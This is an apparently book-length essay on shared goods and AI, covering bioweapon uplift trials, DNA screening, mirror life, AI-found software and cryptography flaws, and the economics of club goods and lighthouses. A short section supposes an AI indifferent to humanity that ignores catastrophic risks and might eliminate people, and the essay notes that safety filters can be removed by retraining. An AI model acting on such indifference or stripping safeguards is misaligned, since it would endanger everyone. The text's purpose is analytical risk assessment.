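So far, money has not been enough to make a biological weapon work. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological weapons and failed each time. The worry is that AI could supply the expertise such a group lacks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the companies' biological safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone over eight weeks on tasks that modelled the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with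 five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

With only nine successes, AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps more often than people without it. But both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lost some confidence in AI, while those without it became surer that it would have helped.

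If AI raised every group's risk in the ten-group example by the same factor of 1.4, the total would go from 9.6 percent to about 13 percent. That figure would be too high for the models in the trial, because it treats every release as the work of a novice who needed help, while trained scientists and accidents may account for most of the risk. It may be too low for current models, because the models used in 2025 often gave participants wrong answers to technical questions, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, though they still cannot supply manual skill in the lab. AI could also increase the number of people who think an attempt is worth making, which a trial with a fixed number of participants cannot measure.

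AI companies now treat some of their models as a biological risk. OpenAI first did so in July 2025, as a precaution. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds, which concerns known kinds of weapons, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In November 2026, the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

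Companies respond to these judgements by making their models refuse dangerous requests, but somebody with bad intentions needs only one capable model that does not refuse. Anyone who can download a model can also train it to stop refusing. A careful company therefore gives the world some time, until a capable model without safeguards becomes available elsewhere. AI can help people use that time well. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's uses in defence deserve at least as much attention as its dangers.

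### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialised companies. These companies can check each order against a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and verify who the customer is. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new DNA screening policy, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders, verify their customers and report suspicious requests. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, which may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and their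 whole institution may face consequences too. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The screening requirement doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who spend their own money. A supplier that sells only to these buyers has little reason to screen orders, though a terrorist would most likely order as one of them. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier. Bipartisan bills in the House and Senate could do this, but neither has become law.

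American law cannot reach a supplier that has no business in the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could do some of what diplomacy has not, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to screen orders. Like Nordhaus's climate club, this approach gives no leverage over a company that can do without those customers. One such company would add little to carbon emissions, but one that sells DNA without screening might be all that an attacker needs.

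Secrecy about which suppliers screen orders can make the weakest supplier less dangerous, because safety then depends, in effect, on the average supplier rather than the worst one. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The goals are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen, for 90 percent to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests, and for there to be enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell who would let an order through. Suppose exactly 80 percent screen, and those that do catch 90 percent of dangerous orders. A bad actor who picks a supplier at random then has a 72 percent chance of being caught, compared with no chance for one who knows which suppliers don't screen.

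That protection would weaken if a buyer could keep trying suppliers until one accepted the order, so it matters that suppliers report the orders they refuse. A rich group can also make screening cheaper for everyone. For example, SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, already gives its screening software away.

### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would have all of these molecules reversed. It doesn't exist, and present life could not evolve into it because too many molecules would have to flip at once.

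In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Some of them had spent years working towards it, and most had at first doubted that it was dangerous. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) focuses on mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might all fail to fight off a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, many predators might be unable to eat it, and most natural antibiotics might not harm it. It could persist in soil and water and keep causing new infections. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

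They also thought that built-in safeguards would not be enough. Even if the first mirror bacterium could survive only in a laboratory, others could remove its safeguards or make a version without them. This is a weakest-link problem across time as well as between groups, because a group that created mirror life and contained it perfectly would still have made it easier for a careless group to create it later.

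Two of the scientists later wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be 10 to 30 years away. Few groups could attempt to make them now, because the work would need large investments and major advances. If five groups could do it and each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a release, the chance of at least one release would be 0.5 percent a year. With 500 such groups, it would be 39 percent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief published in March 2026, warns that progress could lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try. Forecasts of 10 to 30 years are also based on recent rates of progress, which AI may speed up.

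### Scientists who are less worried

Experts disagree widely about the threat from mirror life. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) put the title question to several of them. One answered "Not at all", because nobody had come close to making mirror life, and another was "terrified".

The fullest dissent comes from Zhu (2025), a chemist who makes mirror molecules. He argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. His group spent nearly four years making a single large piece of mirror protein, and a cell contains hundreds or thousands of kinds of component. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and provoke a milder immune response, so researchers are developing dozens of them as drugs. Zhu fears that broad bans would stop this work to prevent something that may never be possible. He would wait until somebody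 builds an ordinary living cell from its parts before deciding what to restrict. He argues that a mirror cell would be much harder to build, so there would still be time to act.

Waiting for that checkpoint is sensible only if a mirror cell would take a long time to build after an ordinary one. Zhu's experience is good evidence that it would at the speed of human laboratories in 2025, but weaker evidence for laboratories that use much better AI. His case against restricting mirror molecules is strong, though, and Adamala and colleagues largely share it. They oppose new limits on most such research and would restrict only a few steps towards a whole organism. The UK government's *Mirror life*, which summarises an expert meeting in January 2025, also distinguishes individual molecules from anything that can copy itself.

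The immune system may cope better than the warning suggests. In Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, the chemical biologist Ratmir Derda points out that some living things already use mirror-image sugars and that the human body can detect them. A mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than its proteins or DNA would alone. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience says he wants scientists to check this next, which they could do without making a mirror organism.

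*Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a preprint from May 2026, uses mathematical models to examine whether mirror organisms could survive in the wild. They would have less to eat, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, and ordinary organisms would compete for the rest. The preprint concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to spread widely. By June its abstract no longer contained that conclusion, only the statement that mirror life "might face severe limitations".

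In *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) replied that the conclusion didn't follow from the models. An invader spreads if it multiplies faster than it dies. Suppose that for every 100 ordinary bacteria in a patch of sea, 50 new ones appear each day and 50 die, 40 of them killed by predators and viruses. Mirror bacteria, with less food, produce only 20 new ones per 100. If they also lose 50, their numbers shrink by 30 percent a day. If predators and viruses don't kill them, they lose only 10, so their numbers grow by 10 percent a day and rise a thousandfold in about ten weeks, until a lack of food or something else stops them.

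In many of the preprint's models, mirror and ordinary bacteria are killed at the same rate, and the mirror bacteria die out. When the models include a predator that eats only ordinary bacteria, mirror bacteria can invade. Most of the people who wrote the reply also signed the 2024 warning, so they had a position to defend, but they are right on this point. It is still unknown how much bacterial death in real seas and soils depends on handedness, and therefore how many places a mirror bacterium could colonise.

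### Why restraint is easier here than with carbon

Unlike cutting carbon emissions, which means giving up cheap energy, a ban on mirror organisms would sacrifice almost nothing. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few likely benefits beyond scientific curiosity and technical ambition. There is therefore hardly any reason to free ride, and people have held back voluntarily. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although public funders in the United States, China and the European Union had all supported work in that direction, some of it as recently as 2019. Several American funders have since said that they will not support such work.

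UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, and the UN board wants governments to agree on red lines. The Carnegie Endowment hosts an international working group on mirror-life policy. But as of February 2026, no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium even on research that aims directly at mirror life. Fady regards a moratorium on that research as the easy part. Scientists disagree much more about components that would bring mirror life closer but also make drugs cheaper to produce.

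Voluntary restraint works well with people who have something to lose, but much less well with the rare person who wants to do harm. If 99 of 100 capable groups never try to release a harmful organism, everyone's safety still depends on the hundredth. The best time to reach an agreement is while the capable groups are few and well known.

### Shelters, stockpiles, clean air and vaccines

A group that can't prevent a release can still prepare for one, sometimes very effectively. New Zealand, with about a quarter of 1 percent of world output, closed its border in March 2020 and had only about 50 deaths from COVID-19 by the end of 2021. This is good evidence for share preservation, since a small group used its own resources to escape most of a global disaster. But being an island helped New Zealand, and it relied on vaccines developed by other countries to reopen safely.

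Protective masks are cheap compared with what a pandemic costs. If a reusable respirator costs $30, a group with a tenth of the world's people and output can give one to each of its roughly 800 million members for $24 billion, or about 0.2 percent of its annual income. The masks protect their wearers whatever other groups do, but somebody also has to keep the food, water and electricity coming, and some of the supplies for that will come from abroad.

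Better ventilation and air filters protect everyone in a building, whoever paid for them. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If clean air halves that number and masks cut it by a further 40 percent, each case leads to 0.9 new ones, so outbreaks die out. But each infected traveller still causes a chain of about ten cases on average, counting the traveller. A thousand arrivals a day would lead to about 10,000 cases a day. A group with clean air therefore gains a lot when its neighbours clean theirs, because fewer infected travellers arrive.

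A vaccine design is a best-shot good, so one group can supply it to the world. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, though testing took most of the year. A group with a tenth of the world's resources could pay for such work many times over, and AI should make it faster. Doses are different, because only one person can use each one. A group's share of resources therefore does much to determine who gets a vaccine first, even though it may not determine whether the vaccine exists. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any doses of a COVID-19 vaccine.

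Mirror bacteria would be much harder to prepare for. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* found that mirror versions of four approved antibiotics had little or no effect on ordinary bacteria, which suggests that the normal drugs would fail against mirror bacteria. A vaccine approach did better, producing strong antibody responses in laboratory tests, but that is far from showing that it would protect against an infection. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life, and any group could use it to warn everyone.

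None of this would save crops or wild plants. Adamala and colleagues expect countermeasures to give only limited or local protection, because nobody could apply them across whole ecosystems. Closing a border to infected travellers would not stop an organism that lives in soil, water and birds.

The last resort is a sealed shelter with its own air and food. If shelter cost $1 million a person, a group that spent 1 percent of an annual income of $10 trillion could house 100,000 people, or one in 8,000 of its 800 million members. Sheltering all of them would take its entire income for 80 years. In a far richer economy the group could shelter more of its members, and a few well-stocked shelters might save the species, but they would be a poor substitute for a living world in which everyone can go outside.

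### An AI that does not need a living world

All ten groups in the calculation are human, so a group that causes a plague also suffers from it. That gives even a selfish group some reason to be careful. The AI that Christiano imagined has no such reason, because it could threaten ecosystems that people need but it does not.

The problem extends beyond the use of such threats in bargaining. Suppose a project carries a 1 percent risk of a disaster in which each of ten human groups would lose 1,000. The group running the project expects to lose 10, so it will spend up to 10 to remove the risk, although removing it is worth 100 to the ten groups together. An AI running the same project would spend nothing if it didn't depend on people or other living things. Such an AI could be the most dangerous of the groups even if it wished no one harm and had a very small share of resources.

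Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a powerful AI indifferent to people would also have reason to get rid of them, since they might interfere with its plans or build a competing AI. This is less likely for now, mainly because AI still depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, so a plague would hurt it too. That protection will weaken if robots learn to do the repairs, and keeping 99 percent of the world's wealth would not restore it.

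### Habitat loss

People are also damaging the living world without releasing engineered organisms, by turning forests, wetlands and grassland into farms, mines and towns. An AI-driven boom could speed this up by increasing demand for land and materials. The damage builds up gradually from many separate decisions, so no single group can cause all of it or stop it.

Unlike with a plague, a group can protect a large part of the living world on its own land. Ecologists often estimate that the number of species in a habitat rises with roughly the fourth root of its area. By that rule, a group that owned a tenth of a forest could save about 56 percent of the forest's species by itself, because most species live in more than one part of the forest. The estimate is too optimistic for species that live only on other people's land and for birds that spend half the year there. Owning the land also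 doesn't protect it from a warmer climate or from an organism that somebody else has released.

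## Shared software and encryption

A group can guard its own computers much as it can guard its own forest, but nearly every group's computers run the same code. For example, phones, cars, televisions and servers all over the world move data with a program called curl. A small team led by the Swedish developer Daniel Stenberg maintains it. Curl is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code for free. Most devices also protect their messages with the same few encryption methods, several of which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose after public competitions. A mistake in such code can expose every group, though a single repair can then protect any group that installs it.

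### Who pays for reliability

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied Hirshleifer's combining rules to computer systems. In his model, each user chooses how much effort to put into keeping a system working. A user gets a value v if the system works, and each unit of effort costs that user c. More effort makes failure less likely, but each further unit helps less than the one before. How much effort a user is willing to make therefore depends on v/c, the ratio of benefit to cost.

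Suppose each step of work costs $1 and removes 1 percent of the remaining risk of failure. A bank that would lose $100,000 from a failure keeps working until the risk is down to 0.1 percent, when one more step would reduce its expected loss by exactly $1. A shop that would lose $2,000 stops at 5 percent.

If reliability depends on total effort or on the best shot, the bank does all the work, because it brings the risk far below the 5 percent at which the shop would stop. Under the weakest-link rule, the shop stops at 5 percent and so does the bank, since more work by the bank alone would change nothing. The bank would do much better to pay for the shop's work as well as its own. Each step would then cost it 2, and it would continue until the risk was 0.2 percent.

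If the work is harder for some users than for others, adding users makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work very easy. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone who finds the work very hard.

Varian also proposes legal remedies. Under the total-effort rule, he would fine whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply, by the amount that the others lost. Under the weakest-link rule everyone has to make an effort, so he would have courts set a standard of care and charge only those who fall short of it. Neither remedy applies to the people who maintain much of the world's shared code. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that open-source projects usually give no guarantees, so no law makes them repair anything. His team repairs curl to protect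 its users and its reputation, and because some of its members sell support to customers who expect secure releases. This is close to Varian's prediction that a few users with a lot at stake will pay and everyone else will free ride.

In the last part of the model, an attacker's effort cancels out the defender's. If defence costs less relative to what it protects than attack costs relative to the possible gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. If defence costs more by this measure, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker attacks anyway. AI would leave the comparison unchanged if it cut both sides' costs in the same proportion, but in 2026 it cut the cost of finding flaws, which both sides want to do, by more than the cost of repairing them, which only defenders have to do.

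### The weakness in HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a new digital signature standard. A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or a website is genuine. A powerful enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could forge most of the signatures now in use, so NIST is looking for "post-quantum" methods that it could not break. HAWK's designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

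An AI model found a weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked with one researcher who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography. The discovery effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking a key of the smallest size had been expected to take 2^64 steps and now takes about 2^38, 67 million times fewer. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but restoring the original security would mean doubling the key size, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic had told the designers in June, and they withdrew HAWK the day after the paper was published. Nobody had put HAWK into use, so no harm was done.

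One company paid for the search, but everyone who might have relied on HAWK benefited. Finding flaws in a standard and designing a sound one are both best-shot tasks. A group with a tenth of world output could pay for 10,000 searches a year at that price with about 0.01 percent of its income.

Skilled people are harder to obtain than searches. In the same project, Claude took a week to find a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves the attack was correct. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the standard may be sound or the search may have missed a flaw.

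The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), called this a perfect moment for the public to gain a new ability to test encryption, because the world is just now choosing and adopting post-quantum methods. A weak candidate is far easier to drop than a standard that billions of devices already use.

### The repair backlog

Ordinary software contains many more flaws than encryption standards do. The French technology site Clubic reported that the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but that share has barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. Users can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

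Anthropic has been one of the largest contributors to finding software flaws with AI. In April 2026, it gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own code for flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). It also searches open-source code itself and keeps a public ledger of the results.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a harsh review of that ledger. By 2 November, the ledger held 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed. In the previous two months, it had gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to the code's maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

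VulnCheck's count of 217 is somewhat unfair. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's figures and found that it included only some of the 629 flaws for which maintainers had published repairs. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has a reason to dramatize. Even so, 629 is only 12 percent of the 5,087 findings listed on Anthropic's dashboard as reported to maintainers. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, though they confirmed 94 percent of those they checked.

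The ledger also leaves out any repairs the partners made quietly in their own products. A company that owns its code has a reason to pay for repairs, and early access let some companies start sooner. The backlog that outsiders can see is in shared code that nobody owns.

Curl, for example, has a small team. Its lead developer wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) that an "avalanche" of reports had overloaded all the key maintainers. On 26 October, the project began handling less serious flaws in public so that outsiders could help. Soon afterwards it joined a free scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Anthropic rated 44 of them as low in severity, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg's weekly letter of 14 November 2026 reports that the team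 considered five of the 45 to be real vulnerabilities and almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs. Another 25 findings arrived in early December, and the team put them aside until after its next release.

Anthropic's service finds flaws in open-source software for free but leaves much of the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidate flaws by hand because it did not have enough people. An earlier Anthropic update had already said that the bottleneck was the human capacity to check flaws, report them, and design and deploy repairs.

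AI is also starting to help with repairs. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 5 December 2026 that more people will have contributed code to curl in 2026 than in any previous year, and that many newcomers are using AI to do it. Curl's maintainers still review every contribution by hand.

Some projects are losing the people they depend on. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that encrypts connections, will stop work on it in April 2027. Stenberg, whose program curl can use the library, wrote in his letter of 16 October 2026 that a new team seemed unlikely to form in time and that curl might have to drop support for it. A group with a tenth of the world's resources could easily afford to prevent losses like this. For $1 billion a year, it could pay five full-time maintainers $200,000 each on each of a thousand important projects, although recruiting people who know the code well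 enough would take longer than getting the money.

### Installing the repairs

A fix protects users only after they install it. Each device maker has to include the new version of curl, and each owner has to update the device. Many can't move to the newest version, so Stenberg's team also applies its fixes to three older ones, which required 43 separate patches for the December release.

Installing a software fix mostly protects the person who installs it, so free riding is less tempting than it is with carbon emissions. A group's share of resources also matters a lot in this part of security, because a rich group can hire people to keep its machines up to date whatever anyone else does.

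Even a group whose own computers are perfectly secure depends on other people's computers. Suppose it relies on 20 outside suppliers for things like payments, spare parts and medical records, and each supplier has a 2 percent chance a year of being stopped by a breach. If these chances are independent, the group has a 33 percent chance of losing at least one supplier in a year. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely victims, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many such places have small security budgets. Like Varian's bank, a rich group that depends on one of them may find it worthwhile to pay for the hospital's or plant's defences.

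### The dispute over secret research

On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that American AI companies had discovered weaknesses affecting some cryptography in current use. One official statement said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, called the discoveries a significant threat, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes. The NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption.

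The next day, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

The two companies replied on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They planned to move their own systems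 to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, years ahead of schedule. The statement did not mention a pause.

Reuters then reported that Google had also paused such work. According to its story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive research and to see any significant finding first. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some officials fear that China could steal the work.

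Secrecy about a flaw makes protection excludable for a time, because those who know about the flaw can defend themselves first. In this case the exclusion is only partial, because the replacement standards are public and a group that knows nothing about the weaknesses can still avoid them by installing the standards. But it can't judge which of its systems to change first or how long it has. With an ordinary software flaw, outsiders may have no way to protect themselves until someone tells them about it or publishes a fix. Access to the best tools for finding such flaws is also restricted. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic now sorts users into three tiers.

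Such weaknesses probably won't stay secret for long. Two companies found them independently, so a third could as well. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese laboratory made the same discoveries 90 days after the joint statement, that would be in early March 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI had finished changing their systems. It might make them sooner, since the American discoveries were already some months old at the time of the statement. It could also take longer, because the laboratory would have to look in the right place and use enough computing power there.

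Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued that week for careful disclosure that doesn't slow research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and accepts that people need time to repair systems before details come out. But she argues that people trust encryption because it has survived many attempts to break it, and that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made a similar point to Reuters, saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest.

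The best argument for a pause is that an adversary could steal an attack that a company has developed and guarded badly. That risk could justify delaying work on a specific attack against encryption that people still depend on. It is a poor reason to stop testing the post-quantum standards that everyone is being told to adopt, especially after two years of human review missed a weakness in HAWK. If American companies stopped, every group would lose the benefit of their tests, while foreign laboratories could carry on. One of Reuters' sources also said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and be forbidden to see it.

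A group with its own strong AI would have less to fear from others keeping flaws secret, because it could search for the flaws itself. In this case, a share of the world's computing power and best models would give the group real independence.

### Building its own software and standards

Such a group could even stop relying on shared code. In a 2024 paper, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source software from scratch would cost about $4 billion. If every company that uses it had to write its own version, the total would be about $8.8 trillion. A group with a tenth of world output could pay the $4 billion with 0.04 percent of one year's income, and AI should lower the cost.

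If the group wrote its own software, its machines would be safe from flaws that existed only in everyone else's code, and it would not lose support when volunteers elsewhere retired. But the new code would have its own mistakes. Users have been finding and reporting bugs in curl for about 30 years, while only the group's own members could do this for a private program. It would take less work to copy the open-source code, keep the copy under the group's control and continue to adopt other people's repairs. That would give the group some protection if the original were neglected, though its copy would still share most of the original's flaws.

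A private encryption standard is riskier than private software. If HAWK could fail after two years of public review, a standard examined only by one group's experts would deserve less confidence. The group could use its own AI to look for flaws in the standard, but rivals could do the same and would have no reason to report what they found.

A group with its own encryption standard would have the most trouble dealing with outsiders, because encryption works only if both ends use the same method. When a customer's old phone can't use a newer method, for example, a shop has to turn the customer away or accept the older, weaker one. China and Russia have national encryption standards, but their banks and websites generally also support the international ones so that foreigners can connect. The group would have to do the same, and would then depend on the common standard for messages that leave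 the group.

A group could run its power stations, waterworks and weapons on private code with no outside connection and lose little. But trade, banking and scientific work need contact with other people, who keep their own copies of whatever the group sends them. An eavesdropper can also store an encrypted message today and read it years later if somebody breaks the encryption. Upgrading its encryption protects the group's future messages, but not the ones others have already recorded.

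## Private substitutes and goods that can be divided

A group that keeps its own copy of curl has a private substitute, something that replaces part of what a shared good provides. Sea walls, private archives and sealed shelters are other examples. This leads to an objection to the whole argument about shared goods. Technology and law determine whether anyone can exclude others from a good, and both can change. A rich enough group could perhaps gain exclusive control of whatever it needs, and its share of resources would then decide how much it got.

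### Clubs

The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1965 that hardly any good is purely public. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains his theory with a swimming pool. Many people can use the same pool, but it gets crowded, and the staff can turn non-members away. Economists now call a good like this a club good. The members have to decide how big the pool should be and how many people should share it, and each answer depends on the other.

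Suppose a pool costs $10,000 a year, the members split the bill equally, and crowding costs each of them $1 a year for every person in the club. With n members, each member's total cost is 10,000/n + n dollars. This is $250 with 50 members, $200 with 100 and $250 with 200, so 100 is the best number. With 100 members, one more would save each of the others about $1 in fees and cost them $1 in crowding, which is Buchanan's condition for the right membership. If a pool twice as big costs twice as much and halves the crowding, the best club has 200 members, and each still bears $200.

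A town of 1,000 people would therefore want ten of the smaller pools. A group with a tenth of the people and money could have its own pool and lose nothing by ignoring everyone else. Share preservation fits such goods very well. A stable climate, by contrast, never gets crowded, so the best club for it includes the whole world.

Buchanan believed that, with flexible enough property law, exclusion was physically possible "in almost all imaginable cases" (quoted in Marciano 2021, *James Buchanan*). His examples even included lighthouses and vaccines. Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2020) object in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* that his theory simply assumes some means of exclusion is available.

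He also thought that people are more likely to cooperate in a small group, where they see how their conduct affects others. In a large group, each person takes everyone else's behaviour as given and free rides, so the state has to step in. Ten groups would count as a small number, but in the climate example, which also had ten, every coalition of more than three fell apart.

### Lighthouses

In *The Lighthouse in Economics*, Coase (1974) reports that private individuals built at least ten lighthouses in England between 1610 and 1675, while Trinity House, the seamen's guild with authority over seamarks, built none. A builder presented a petition from shipowners, obtained a patent from the Crown, and charged each ship a toll for passing the light. Agents, often customs officers, collected the tolls in port. John Stuart Mill had written in 1848 that nobody would build a lighthouse for profit,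 because ships at sea cannot be made to pay. Coase concluded that private enterprise could provide lighthouses if the government established and enforced the property rights.

Paul Samuelson argued that a toll that keeps any ship away is wasteful, because letting one more ship use a lighthouse costs nothing. Coase replied that the tolls were too small to keep many ships away, and that the shipowners who paid them closely monitored the spending.

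Critics have questioned how private the system was and how well it worked. Dunn, Bogart and colleagues (2021), in *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision*, summarise David Van Zandt's argument that it was a mixed system because the state made sure ships paid. Bertrand (2006), in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*, disputed Coase's view that the system was fairly efficient. Bogart, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *Organizations and efficiency in public services*, found that in the early 1800s organisations under more private control charged higher fees and cost more to run. Sweden also had private lighthouses, but they played only a marginal part, according to Lindberg (2015) in *The Swedish lighthouse system 1650–1890*.

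The best evidence for Coase's view may be the Nore lightship, which began work in the Thames estuary in 1731. Candela and Geloso (2018) show in *The Lightship in Economics* that it made a profit without the government enforcing payment, though it had an unusually good position on the route in and out of London.

Lighthouse tolls worked because most ships had to call at a British port. Coase acknowledged that foreign ships that sailed past without stopping paid nothing, and he asked which government was supposed to make them pay. Ten groups that share a climate are all in the position of those foreign ships, because there is no place where a toll could be collected from them and no government above them to impose one.

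English harbour authorities could collect money for lights more easily than the patent holders could. They charged only the ships that entered their own harbours, and they funded lights together with docks and piers, so a ship that wanted a berth had to help pay for the light. Nordhaus's climate club works in a similar way, since it ties a good that nobody can withhold to market access, which the members can withhold.

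### Goods that become more private, or more public

Tyler Cowen took the argument further in 1985. In Rayamajhee and Paniagua's summary, he held that publicness depends on the technology, how the good is distributed, how much of it there is, which unit is considered and how strongly people want it, rather than on the good itself. A wide road is non-rival at midnight but rival at eight in the morning. Anyone with an aerial could watch a television broadcast until companies learned to scramble the signal. Economist Writing Every Day's *Excluding “Non-Excludable” Goods* describes a related argument by Fred Foldvary and Daniel Klein that the case for calling a good non-excludable depends on the technology of the day.

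New technology can also make a good more public. Conversable Economist's *An update concerning the economics of lighthouses* (2020) quotes the historian Theresa Levitt on how this happened to lighthouses. Early private lighthouses mostly marked harbours and burned candles or coal, visible from no more than about five miles away. From the 1820s, Fresnel lenses threw the light as far as the horizon, so lighthouses could guide ships along empty coasts. Tolls were hard to collect there, and no private owner invested in the new lenses.

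Cowen was right that the line between public and private goods moves, but it is much harder to move for some goods than for others. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Public Goods and Externalities*, he concedes that markets alone could hardly have protected the ozone layer, because rights to the air are hard to define and enforce.

### Electricity and water near data centres

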